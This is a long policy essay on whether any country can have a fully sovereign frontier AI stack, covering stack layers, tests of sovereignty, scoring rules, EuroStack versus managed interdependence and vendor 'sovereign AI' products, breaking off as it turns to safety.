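# Whether any country can have a fully sovereign frontier AI stack, and what that means for safety

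## The parts of an AI system and four strict tests of sovereignty

Sovereign AI is the idea that a country should control the AI it relies on, instead of depending on foreign companies and, through them, on foreign governments. It has been a common aim of national policy since about 2023. India, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and many other countries back national computing centres or national language models to pursue this aim. Even the United States, home to most of the industry, has a plan to reduce its dependence on foreign supply chains.

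Full sovereignty is hard to achieve because frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time, depend on a supply chain in which a few firms in a few countries perform steps that almost nobody else can. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing power and China has 15%. Other governments have to choose which dependencies to remove and which to accept, and the choice affects safety as well as trade and defence. A state that insists on its own model may get one that is weaker or has been tested by fewer people, while a state that relies on someone else's may suddenly lose access to it.

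Whether any country can be fully sovereign depends on what the parts of an AI system are and what counts as controlling them. People disagree far more about what counts as control than about what the parts are.

### The layers of the stack

An AI stack is everything that goes into training and running an AI system. Minerals and energy are at the bottom. The next layer is chips, especially accelerators, which are designed for the calculations used in AI. Making an accelerator involves several countries. Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market, designs its accelerators, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using chip-printing machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it working.

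Data centres house thousands of accelerators and supply them with power, cooling and fast network links. Cloud software divides the computing power among many users, so a ministry or a start-up can rent it without owning a data centre. The next layers are data and models. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Many developers start with a base model, which someone has already trained on broad data, and adapt it, for example by training it further in a national language. The top layer is applications, such as a chatbot or a tax office's document reader.

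Sources divide the AI stack into different numbers of layers. *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (Huang, 2026), by Nvidia's chief executive, has five, which CSET lists as energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report of the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels, separates out minerals, networks and data, and adds talent and governance as requirements for every layer. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, has the most detailed breakdown, with 14 layers and 137 elements. An element is a distinct input, capability, service or enabling condition, such as helium, chip design or data centre capacity.

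The level of detail matters because a country can look well supplied in all five layers and still depend entirely on foreigners for an element within one of them. Governments do seem to overlook some of these elements. The Cambridge team read 117 policy and regulatory documents and found that about a third of all references to elements concerned just four: public subsidy, standards bodies, rules on hosting and data, and national datasets. A third of the 137 elements did not appear in any document.

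Liu and Turobov also distinguish two ways a country can take part in the chain. A country has a headquarters-linked position in an element if a firm based there supplies that element, wherever the factory is. It has a territorial position if the mining, manufacturing or operation happens on its soil, whoever owns the firm. The two counts can differ widely. Swiss firms hold nine positions, but Switzerland's territory hosts only one. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips for foreign customers.

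Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of position establishes government control. A government can tax, regulate or even seize a foreign-owned plant, but the designs, know-how and supply contracts stay with the owner abroad. A headquarters gives the government legal reach over the firm's managers, but production may take place in a country whose government has other plans. Turobov sets a stricter standard for control in research publicised by the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), arguing that a government that cannot inspect how an AI system works, or challenge the rules it runs under, has access to the system but no real power over it.

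*Beyond Training* (2026) summarises a scheme by Hawkins and colleagues that further divides computing power by the country where a data centre stands, the nationality of the company that runs it, and the nationality of the company that sold the accelerators. A data centre outside Paris that belongs to an American cloud company and is full of Nvidia chips would be French on the first count and American on the other two. A French minister could truthfully call it computing capacity in France, but that would describe only its location.

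### Training a model and running one

The stack does two different jobs, training and inference. In training, the developer starts with nearly random parameters, feeds the model enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Inference means running the finished model. The parameters stay fixed, and the hardware only has to compute an answer to each request.

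The two jobs put different loads on the infrastructure. Training a large model ties thousands of accelerators together so tightly that they behave as a single machine, and a delay anywhere holds up the rest. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, compares the two from a network engineer's point of view:

| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Power demand | High, in bursts | Sustained |
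| Cooling stress | Extreme | Moderate to high |
| Network demand | Very high | High |
| Ease of moving the work elsewhere | Low | Medium |

These ratings are relative, not measured. The last row matters in practice because a frontier training run has to happen where the power, cooling and network already exist, and a country without such a site cannot make up for it with better software. Inference can start small, since an operator can copy a trained model to several modest sites near its users, but a popular service runs day and night and may well use more energy over its life than the training did.

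So a state may be able to run inference but not train anything near the frontier. Lehdonvirta and colleagues divide countries into a "Compute North" with enough infrastructure to develop AI, a "Compute South" with infrastructure suited mainly to deploying it, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. As *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes, the evidence is a census of public cloud hardware. It would miss a government's private cluster, though few governments are likely to have an undisclosed one large enough to change their country's category.

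A country in the Compute South can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can run without the developer's continuing permission, and host it at home. It can also train that model a little further on local data, which takes far less hardware than training one from scratch. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat sovereignty over training and sovereignty over inference as separate goals that a state can pursue singly or together. They warn that a state running its own model still needs updates, corrections and connections to other services, each of which can make it dependent on foreign suppliers again. A state that can only run models can also keep using the ones it has downloaded, but it can't build their successors.

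### How digital sovereignty became AI sovereignty

Governments were using the language of sovereignty for digital technology before frontier AI existed. China set out a policy of "cyber sovereignty" in a 2010 white paper, meaning state control over the information that crosses its borders and the companies that carry it. The European Union later adopted the broader term "digital sovereignty", which covers the choices open to a whole society, and pursued it largely through regulation such as its data protection law. Among the narrower terms that developed alongside these, *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes data sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction over personal and government data, from cloud sovereignty, which concerns where a service runs and who has access to it.

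These debates were about content and data. With AI, the concern shifted to the supply chain, because a country can keep all its data at home and still be unable to obtain AI accelerators. Dale (2025), in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, dates the first prominent use of "sovereign AI" to European policy discussions around 2020, and its wider popularity to an Nvidia earnings call in November 2023, when Huang began to promote it. Dale notes that Nvidia had a commercial interest in doing so, since states were the next customers with large budgets. Other vendors now sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that this could let sellers define the term.

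AI sovereignty has no settled definition. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) observes that earlier debates over internet, data and digital sovereignty never produced a stable definition either, and that the vagueness was politically useful. The institute divides current state-level usage into a "harder" notion, in which every component is domestic, and a "softer" one, in which the government keeps some strategic control and regulatory leverage over its dependencies.

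Dale defines sovereignty strictly, as control over the whole life of an AI system, from collecting data to governing the deployed product, without depending on foreign platforms or corporations. Dale calls this "full-stack" sovereignty and concludes that, on a strict reading, only China arguably has it, while the United States is sovereign in practice because it can rely on the foreign suppliers it needs. In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) describe a similar view, which they regard as dominant, that ties sovereignty to building, owning and being able to reproduce the stack. Unlike Dale, they conclude that the United States qualifies, and China to a lesser extent.

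CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, also uses the term "full stack", with India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan as its examples. Its definition is different, but the facts are not in dispute. CNAS asks whether a jurisdiction has working programmes in compute, models and data, and a national computing centre can count as a compute programme even if every accelerator in it is imported.

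Tanner and colleagues define AI sovereignty loosely, as a spectrum of strategies for increasing a country's capacity to make its own decisions, and explicitly say they do not mean autarky. They judge full-stack sovereignty "structurally infeasible" for almost any country and recommend managed interdependence, which means accepting foreign inputs while mapping and diversifying those dependencies and bargaining over them. CSET prefers the term "partial sovereignty" because, it argues, all real stacks are hybrids and policymakers need a term for what they actually have.

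Governments tend to define sovereignty to suit their own interests. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told governments at a summit in India in February 2026 that they could gain sovereign AI by adopting the American stack and holding it "within your borders, under your control". In the European Union, sovereignty has meant keeping foreign cloud providers away from sensitive work. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) compares the European usage with Malaysia's. Malaysia hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres so that it can always switch between them. A European official could reasonably describe this as giving sovereignty away, because it exposes infrastructure on Malaysian soil to both American and Chinese law.

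Cruzes also distinguishes between legal and operational sovereignty, which applies to all of these. Legal sovereignty concerns jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership. Operational sovereignty is the ability to see what the system is doing, decide how to respond and act on that decision. For example, a state can own a data centre outright but lack the electricity to run it.

The soft definitions are useful because countries want different things from AI. A government whose main concern is that no chatbot speaks its language well has no obvious reason to build a chip factory. But a spectrum only lets us compare how much control countries have, not determine whether any country has full control. Stanford HAI adds that the softer notion can create a false sense of security, because vendors keep their leverage.

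### Four tests

Deciding whether a country's AI stack is fully sovereign requires definitions of sovereignty that a stack can fail to meet. Four such definitions cover most of the concerns raised in the competing accounts.

- The self-sufficiency test: a stack passes if domestic suppliers make every essential input.
- The jurisdiction test: a stack passes if no foreign government can lawfully compel its operators to disclose data or stop service.
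- The provenance test: a model passes if its developer trained it from scratch, without foreign weights or components.
- The cut-off test: a stack passes if it keeps working, and its owners can renew it, after foreign suppliers refuse all further service.

The Cambridge map shows how hard it is to achieve self-sufficiency, the more demanding of Stanford HAI's notions of sovereignty. To count as domestic, a firm must have both its headquarters and its factories in the country. Otherwise, a foreign government could shut down a factory on its territory or give orders to a firm headquartered there.

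The jurisdiction test is about law alone, and storing data at home is not enough to pass it. Singh and Sengupta point out that a localisation rule fixes where data is stored but still lets a foreign company manage it, and that company's home government can give it orders.

The provenance test covers only the model, not the underlying hardware. South Korea's national model programme applies a test of this kind by requiring models to be built from scratch.

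The second half of the cut-off test is harder to pass than the first. Accelerators that a country has already bought will keep working after an embargo. Dale found no evidence of remote kill switches in Nvidia's chips, but points to driver updates and software locks as ways to restrict them, and expects any chip to be outdated within a couple of years. The buyer will then be limited to whatever replacements export controls allow.

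An AI system can pass one of the tests and fail the others. Suppose a ministry buys Nvidia accelerators, installs them in a building it owns, staffs the building with its own civil servants and runs a Chinese open-weight model on them. No foreign government can lawfully order those civil servants to hand over data or switch the service off, so the stack passes the jurisdiction test. It fails the self-sufficiency test because of the chips and the provenance test because of the model. It would keep working at first after a cut-off, but the ministry could not replace the hardware as it aged, so it fails the cut-off test too. The European Commission's cloud rules recognise a similar intermediate state, in which a service keeps running without updates or security patches.

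The tests partly overlap. A self-sufficient stack should also survive a cut-off, because it does not depend on foreign suppliers. But a country could import half its inputs and still pass the cut-off test, provided it could make substitutes before its stocks ran out. A self-sufficient stack could also fail the jurisdiction test, since an otherwise entirely domestic cloud company may have a subsidiary and customers abroad, where a foreign court can put pressure on it.

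### Why the scoring rule matters

Even people who agree on a test can reach opposite verdicts if they add up the layers differently. Take a country with four layers of equal weight, each scored from 0 to 1 for domestic control. It scores 0.9 on three of them and 0 on the fourth, which might be chips. A weighted sum gives

$$0.25 \times (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0) = 0.675,$$

which looks like a country about two-thirds of the way to sovereignty. A strict test requires every essential layer, so the score is the lowest of the four, and the lowest is 0.

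The two rules make different assumptions about how the layers relate. A weighted sum treats them as substitutes, so that strength in data can make up for weakness in chips, while the minimum assumes that the weakest layer limits the whole stack. The minimum is clearly the better description of the physical layers. Cruzes explains that, in engineering terms, each layer can work more efficiently within the limits set by the layer below but cannot get around them. For example, if a country's accelerators never arrive, it cannot train a model on them, however much well-curated national text it has.

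Published indices mostly add. Singh and Sengupta define their sovereignty index as

$$S = w_D D + w_C C + w_M M + w_N N,$$

where the four terms are a country's capacity in data, compute, models and norms (local languages, values and cultural priorities), and the weights sum to one. They do recognise that the layers depend on one another. Their formula for control over models includes a bonus that grows with the product of data and compute, and that bonus vanishes if either is zero. But the rest of the formula depends only on spending on models, so a country with no compute at all can still approach full marks for model control, and for data and norms besides. To be fair to Singh and Sengupta, they built the index to help a planner decide where the next rupee should go, and a sum is a sensible tool for that job. It tells the planner very little about an embargo.

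The same thing happens when analysts count layers. Tanner and colleagues place the European Union in their top group, beside the United States and China, because its member states lead in every layer except compute hardware. Under a minimum rule, that one exception could decide the whole result. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* gives equal weight to six dimensions, including operational sovereignty. If each dimension is scored out of 100, a country with zero for operational sovereignty and full marks on the others would score 83.3, slightly above the United Kingdom's actual 83.2. The index is meant to measure national AI economies, not independence, but people could easily quote its rankings as evidence of independence.

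The European Commission uses both rules when it buys cloud services. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) weights eight objectives, with supply chain sovereignty the heaviest at 20%, so a bidder with nothing on supply chain and full marks elsewhere would score 80%. But that bidder would be excluded before scores were compared. Under the Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, a bidder's overall assurance level is the lowest it reaches on any objective, and the weighted score only compares bidders that have cleared the required minimum.

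The minimum rule has its own weaknesses. It gives a zero both to a country that lacks one input and to a country that lacks all of them, so a government can't use it to measure progress. The result also depends on how finely the stack is divided. If "compute" is a single layer, scored as the average of four components with three at 1 and one at 0, the layer scores 0.75. If the four components are scored separately, the minimum falls to 0, though nothing in the country has changed. With 137 elements in place of four layers, almost every country will have a zero somewhere. The result then depends on which elements count as essential, and so on which ones a state could do without, replace or stockpile, and for how long.

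## How much of the supply chain a state must control: the rival positions

If one missing input can stop an entire AI stack, a government has to decide which inputs it can safely leave under foreign control. Advocates of self-reliance want to leave as few as possible, and to build the stack at home or within a bloc of allies. Advocates of managed interdependence think nearly every country would fail at this, and would rather have countries depend on a wider range of suppliers and negotiate the terms. Other critics argue that much of what companies sell to governments as sovereign AI still leaves them dependent on foreign suppliers.

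### Self-reliance

The argument for self-reliance is that a foreign government can coerce a country by controlling a single layer of its AI stack, provided the country can't replace that layer. A country with its own data centres, models and engineers but no accelerator supply of its own is still open to pressure, and it has more to lose than a country that never built anything.

Recent trade disputes support this. According to Tanner and colleagues, China did 60% of the world's rare earth mining in 2024 and has a near-monopoly on processing, and when it restricted exports of rare earths and battery-making equipment, the effect on the United States was abrupt. Beijing later suspended some of the controls, but it could easily bring them back now that it has seen them work. If China can put this pressure on the country with the world's strongest AI industry, smaller countries have good reason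 to worry. The United States has the same kind of power. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) notes that US export controls on Nvidia chips significantly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

China has pursued self-reliance for two decades. Its 2006 national science plan made "indigenous innovation" a central aim and sought to cut dependence on foreign technology to below 30% by 2020. The plan's definition of the term also included absorbing imported technology and improving on it. Beijing backed the policy with money and a protected market. It shut out Google, Facebook and Twitter, and it requires foreign companies to keep their infrastructure in China and work with domestic partners.

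Tanner and colleagues judge that China now comes closer than any other country to controlling every layer, although its chips still lag behind Nvidia's. It is hard to say how much of this the policy achieved, because China also has a huge home market and many engineers. Most countries could not copy these advantages whatever policy they chose.

The main European proposal is EuroStack, which started as a cross-party initiative in the European Parliament in late 2024. Its best-known advocate, the economist and digital policy adviser Francesca Bria, argued in *European Digital Independence* (2024) that relying on foreign cloud and AI services exposes Europe's sensitive data and strategic assets to foreign law. Her main example was the US CLOUD Act, under which American authorities can demand data from American companies without European consent.

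*EuroStack* (Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025) added an economic case. More than 80% of Europe's digital technology comes from abroad. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have almost 70% of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider has 2%. Europe uses about 20% of the world's microchips but makes 9%. Nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a billion-dollar valuation between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. On this view, dependence leads to more dependence because the profits and engineers go to the companies that are already ahead.

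Bria and her co-authors propose spending €300 billion over ten years, with the first €10 billion paying for demonstration projects chosen through an open competition. They want a "Europe-first" purchasing rule, under which buyers choose European products unless an objective assessment of strategic risks justifies an exception. In a commentary for CEPS (2025), supporters of the plan described a European Sovereign Technology Fund that would draw on EU, national, philanthropic and private money. They said it would also help stop foreign buyers from acquiring strategic firms, as they did with the chip designer Arm and the AI laboratory DeepMind.

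None of this amounts to a complete European stack. Bria and colleagues call full self-sufficiency "neither feasible nor desirable". In its pitch to policymakers, EuroStack (2025) proposed "pooling and federating" Europe's existing assets, which are scattered across many countries and projects, and stressed that it was not asking for public ownership. EuroStack belongs in the self-reliance camp because of its reasoning about leverage and its buying rule, but its programme is much milder than China's.

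Critics often price it as if it were the stronger version. For instance, *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats the €300 billion as the proponents' own estimate for "an end-to-end set of European options". It uses the figure to show how little money is on offer, since the European Commission's proposed Competitiveness Fund would give about €55 billion to digital leadership. There is a shortfall on either reading, but if €300 billion buys only shared capacity, an end-to-end stack must cost more.

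EuroStack's supporters reply that the sum is modest by international standards. In CEPS's commentary they compare it with €1.4 trillion for Made in China 2025, Beijing's ten-year plan for technological independence, and €280 billion for the US CHIPS Act, which they describe as support for a single layer. The American comparison is misleading because most of the act's $280 billion was for general scientific research, and only about $53 billion was for chips.

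EuroStack's budget looks smaller beside private spending. The proposal would average €30 billion a year across everything from chips to cloud services. Meta alone spent over $30 billion (€26 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2024, according to *Digital Sovereignty*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington. Intel's planned chip factory in Germany, which the company delayed in 2024, would have cost €30 billion, about as much as a full year of EuroStack.

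Opponents also attack the buying rule. ECIPE, a free-trade think tank in Brussels, argues that strict "Buy European" mandates would force many of EuroStack's own corporate backers to give up leading cloud, AI and cybersecurity services, making them less competitive. Its paper *EuroStack's Hypocrisy* predicts billions of euros of waste. This objection is strong against a mandate without exceptions but weaker against the rule that Bria and her co-authors propose. However, a rule with generous exceptions might not move much business to European suppliers.

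Another reply is that the threat is exaggerated. *ICT Beyond Borders* (Bauer and Pandya, 2024) argues that American technology companies have invested so much in European data centres, staff and research that they would be very reluctant to leave, which makes a sudden cut-off of digital services unlikely. This plausibly describes the companies' incentives, but their government may have different ones. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department directive took Anthropic's newest models out of service for 19 days, as theCUBE Research's *Ecosystem Lock-Up* notes.

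Europe's own record is perhaps the hardest evidence for the EuroStack camp to answer. Bria and colleagues acknowledge that Gaia-X, an earlier attempt at a sovereign European cloud, suffered from competing national agendas, red tape and the lack of a common vision. They conclude that Europe needs a more ambitious and better coordinated plan, but a sceptic could take the same history as evidence that Europe is bad at carrying out such plans.

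### Managed interdependence

Tanner and colleagues make the fullest case for managed interdependence in their joint report for Brookings and CEPS. They start from the small number of suppliers at the bottom of the stack, which include TSMC, ASML, South Korean memory makers, Japanese equipment firms and China's mineral refiners. Some steps depend on a single firm, and new capacity takes years to build.

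Copying these suppliers is expensive because a factory that serves one country spreads its fixed costs over far fewer chips than one that serves the world. Research is also hard to nationalise, because much of it comes from collaboration across borders. Tanner and her co-authors expect that if many states tried to build their own stacks anyway, they would duplicate investment, fragment supply chains and leave some of the new capacity idle.

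These are good reasons to think full independence would be very costly, but they do not quite establish that it is "structurally infeasible". A step with one supplier today could have two in fifteen years if a government were willing to lose enough money on it. The phrase is more convincing for a country like Portugal than for China, and Tanner and her co-authors allow for this by writing "almost any country".

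Their alternative is to go through the stack layer by layer and ask four questions:

- Would losing this layer create a bottleneck for the rest of the stack?
- Can the government improve its position within a realistic period, such as three to five years?
- Are there real alternatives, or does one firm or one country dominate?
- Where dependence is unavoidable, can rules, extra suppliers or technical design reduce the exposure?

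For advanced chips, the answers to the first three questions are discouraging for most countries. Losing access would cripple training, a new leading-edge factory takes too long to build, and there are few other suppliers. On the fourth question, Tanner and her co-authors recommend keeping reserve stocks, supporting alternative chip designs and helping to spread manufacturing across several allied countries. Cloud services look more manageable, because a government can split its work between providers now and insist on software that it can move between them. Tanner's team also recommends contractual safeguards, but concedes that these have limits "under geopolitical stress", which is when a government would need them.

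Most countries, they argue, have the best chance of real control at the top of the stack, in applications fitted to local laws, languages and industries. They give larger players more specific advice. They advise the European Union to put computing centres where energy is cheap and demand is high, rather than giving every member state a share. It should also avoid relying on a single type of chip and set explicit sovereignty criteria for public purchasing, covering ownership, jurisdiction over data, transparency and control of infrastructure. In the near term it should concentrate on specialised models, while continuing to invest in frontier models for the longer term.

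The United States gets similar advice about its own weak points, which are minerals, energy and its reliance on chip manufacturing in Asia. It has already persuaded TSMC to build a factory in Arizona and has signed minerals agreements with Japan, Malaysia, Thailand and others. Tanner and colleagues note that many of these agreements are non-binding frameworks and promises of future investment. They also think Washington should sell other countries the parts of the stack they need and stop talking about American "dominance", because it alarms the allies it wants as customers.

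The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, takes a similar position but worries most about countries shutting themselves off from the best systems. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) describes three goals that no state can maximise together: control over its systems, access to frontier capability, and coherence between its regulatory, industrial, budgetary and foreign policies. For example, a state that insists on domestic suppliers gains control but loses capability. The paper recommends keeping enough computing power at home for critical services such as health care and national security, and securing access to foreign frontier models for much of the rest. It also advises governments to pool their demand, so that suppliers have more reason to offer good terms.

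Luca Belli, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro who has studied AI sovereignty in the BRICS countries, puts more weight on knowledge. His *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) defines sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. His framework has eight layers, including education and research, cybersecurity, and AI safety frameworks, which a government cannot acquire by buying a data centre. A state could therefore import most of its hardware and still increase its sovereignty by training people who can inspect the systems it uses.

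In *AI and sovereignty*, the economist Tera Allas (2026) questions how much damage a cut-off would do. She argues that people underestimate how many substitutes there are, and cites a McKinsey finding that other supplier countries exist for three-quarters of concentrated trade. She distinguishes four ways around a blocked import. A buyer can switch to a similar product, as food companies could use synthetic vanillin if Madagascar stopped exporting vanilla. A manufacturer can make the same product by another process. People can go back to an older technology, such as a paper map. Finally, a country can rebuild the industry from scratch, at great expense and over many years.

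All four have rough equivalents in AI. A government that loses access to a proprietary model can use an open-weight one, and a laboratory without the newest accelerators can train more slowly on older ones. But McKinsey's finding also implies that a quarter of concentrated trade has no ready alternative, and the most advanced chips and the machines that print them seem to fall in that quarter. Allas's argument is therefore more reassuring for a country that wants to keep public services running than for one that wants to stay at the frontier, since relying on a slower or older substitute may mean leaving the frontier.

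The usual objection to managed interdependence is that the dependence is unequal, since Nvidia can do without most of its national customers much more easily than they can do without Nvidia. García-Herrero and Dutta call this the "N-2 problem": if only the United States and China can build and reproduce the stack, every other state depends on one or both. Adding suppliers does not help much when they are all subject to the same government. A ministry that splits its work between Amazon, Microsoft and Google is safer from a price rise or a technical failure at one of them, but no safer from an order by the US government.

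Song and colleagues argue that a country can gain leverage over the whole supply chain by becoming indispensable in one part of it, as the Netherlands has through ASML. Few countries have a comparable company, however, and even the Dutch have less freedom than ASML's monopoly might suggest, since American pressure led them to restrict its sales to China.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC donate to Brookings, and Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to CEPS. All of them would probably lose business if large customers became self-reliant. The Brookings and CEPS report discloses the donations and states that none influenced its findings. Some of its advice would not please the donors, such as using public purchasing to build up European suppliers and making it easier to leave a cloud provider. Its judgements of what is "feasible", which rest partly on qualitative assessments,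 still call for more caution than its facts about who makes what.

In Europe the two camps overlap. CEPS supported the EuroStack report, and its director of research, Andrea Renda, contributed to it and also co-wrote the CEPS-Brookings report. Both camps reject full self-sufficiency and want public purchasing to favour European suppliers in some places. They differ mainly on the default. EuroStack's rule would require a buyer to justify choosing a foreign product, while managed interdependence would require a government to justify the expense of replacing one.

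### Dependence sold as sovereignty

Companies already sell states finished sovereign AI products. Sovereign AI reportedly accounts for about $30 billion, or 14%, of Nvidia's revenue. In a July 2026 report for Stanford HAI, Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed the main offerings of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, and looked less systematically at smaller firms around the world. They concluded that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the companies that sell them.

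Nvidia sells "AI factories", ready-made data centres with chips, networking and software. The company or its partners have set up or begun to set up these in 25 countries. A national telecommunications company often runs the machines, so the data stays in the country. Such a stack could pass the jurisdiction test but not the cut-off test, because the replacement chips also come from Nvidia. Moving to a rival such as AMD or Intel would mean rewriting a lot of code.

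Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, which had 18 projects under way in June 2026, OpenAI adapts its models to local languages and needs and in some cases helps finance data centres to run them. The customer cannot inspect or modify the underlying model and has little control over OpenAI's plans. For example, OpenAI chose to shelve its Stargate UK data centre project, a setback for the British government, which had counted on it.

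Smaller suppliers only partly avoid foreign dependence. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the non-American firms they reviewed all had notable foreign dependencies, such as Nvidia's chip designs, TSMC's factories or base models from foreign laboratories. Sovereign Australia AI, for example, offers the Australian market data centres and models that run on Nvidia chips. Meinhardt's co-author James Landay says in Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) that governments can become more independent by funding start-ups, but not self-sufficient.

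The survey relies on public announcements, so it is better evidence of what companies promise than of how dependent their customers become. It does not compare a country's position before and after a purchase. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and Landay is a consultant to Google. These ties would normally raise suspicions of leniency, so the critical findings are, if anything, more credible. The recommendation that governments "calibrate" their interdependence suits the funders' interests better.

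*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* adds a historical argument based on the foreign companies that ran the Middle East's oil industry in the twentieth century. Aramco, then an American company, presented its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership that would modernise the nation, much as Nvidia now talks of partnership and national AI leadership. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company used complicated royalty formulas to turn political disputes over control of the oil into technical ones over how to share the proceeds.

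The most useful parallel with the oil industry is about skills. Foreign oil companies trained local workers to operate their equipment but kept most of the engineering and research elsewhere. When governments later nationalised the industry, they owned the wells but still needed foreign experts. In India, Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers as part of its sovereign AI work. Its toolkit for building models, NeMo, is open source, but using it in a finished product requires a licence, which starts at $4,500 a year per Nvidia chip. At that price, a national centre with 10,000 chips would pay $45 million a year. The study suggests judging sovereign AI deals by how much technology they transfer, especially whether people learn skills they can use on any supplier's equipment.

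The analogy with oil has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. Oil companies paid to extract something a country already had, but AI companies are selling something it lacks. AI customers also look worse off than oil states. When Saudi Arabia took over Aramco, the oil was still in the ground and went on producing income for decades, whereas a government that seized an AI data centre would own chips that were going out of date.

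The vendors dispute that buying from them leaves a country dependent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says every country should "own the production of their own intelligence", and the company argues that it supplies the equipment while the customer owns the data, the data centre and the models built there. OpenAI argues more modestly that most countries can't achieve true independence in models and should aim for well-adapted access to the best ones. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services. The large cloud companies can also point to price. Quartz reports that their size lets them bargain with Nvidia in a way that individual countries can't, and that they can supply computing power faster and more cheaply than a government starting from nothing.

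Much of the vendors' answer is true. Meinhardt and colleagues agree that the products meet real needs and that many of them give local developers access to powerful chips for the first time. A country with no AI computing of its own is probably better off with an Nvidia data centre than without one. But the vendors mostly address where the data is stored and who runs the machines. The most they can offer against a cut-off is a promise to go to court, which they would have no reason to make if their home governments had no power over them.

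### What the disagreement turns on

Allas suggests treating sovereignty as insurance, and this is a good way to see which facts matter. A domestic capability is worth paying for if

$$pL + R > C,$$

where $p$ is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, $L$ is the loss that the domestic capability would prevent, $R$ is what it earns each year even if no cut-off happens, for instance in skills and bargaining power, and $C$ is its extra yearly cost compared with buying abroad. The symbols are not hers, but the reasoning is.

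Most of the public argument has been about $C$, and the estimates are far apart:

| What the money would pay for | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Digital leadership, in the Commission's proposed fund | about €55 billion | CERRE |
| EuroStack's shared European capacity | €300 billion over ten years | Bria and colleagues |
| Matching American companies in cloud and AI | at least €500 billion over ten years | *Digital Sovereignty* |
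| Complete technological independence for the EU | €3.6 trillion over ten years | CEPA, cited by ITIF |

The highest figure is about 65 times the lowest, mainly because the rows describe different things. The €3.6 trillion covers chip factories, software, hardware, digital services, staff and opportunity costs, meaning what Europe could have earned by using the money elsewhere. ITIF's *Pursuing Digital Sovereignty Could Cost Europe Estimated Trillions Over 10 Years* (2026), from a technology policy think tank in Washington, calls this total conservative. But CEPA's article describes at least one of the components, €200 billion for European versions of services such as maps, search and video, as a "rough estimate", so the total is best read as an order of magnitude.

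Even so, whether the spending is worthwhile depends heavily on the goal. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a serious cut-off, and ignore $R$. Complete independence, at €360 billion a year, would pay for itself only if it prevented a loss of €7.2 trillion, or about 40% of the EU's annual GDP. EuroStack, at €30 billion a year, would need to prevent a loss of €600 billion, or a little over 3%. The second target is easier to reach, but EuroStack would also prevent less of the damage, because Europe would still import its most advanced chips. A government may reasonably pay more than the expected loss it avoids, as people do for ordinary insurance, because it could not easily recover from the worst case.

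Whether a country can build the missing layers determines how much of $L$ it can avoid. A programme that spends ten years on a chip factory and ends up two generations behind gives public services some protection but frontier research very little. China is the main test of how much money and persistence can achieve, and the answer could differ between layers, because cloud software and models are much easier to reproduce than the machines that print chips.

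$p$ is the hardest value to estimate, partly because "cut-off" covers very different events. A permanent embargo on a close ally seems unlikely. Delays, licence conditions and short suspensions are more common but do less damage. An estimate based on the mild cases would exaggerate the case for a full domestic stack, while one based only on total embargoes would miss most of the pressure governments face.

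The customer's choices also affect $p$. A foreign state has less to gain from threatening a government that can quickly move its essential services to domestic machines. That favours a modest fallback, which could discourage a threat at a small fraction of the cost of a complete stack. It would not protect a country whose economy depended on the very best models, because it could not replace them.

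## What national AI projects do to safety: the rival positions

Governments mostly start national AI projects because they fear dependence, and safety is rarely a consideration. The memo *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a June 2026 workshop. It reports that many middle powers (influential countries other than the United States and China) regard cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue AI agents as remote problems compared with economic pressure and access to technology. But a project started for economic reasons can still make AI more or less dangerous, and there are serious arguments for both outcomes.

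### Two kinds of harm

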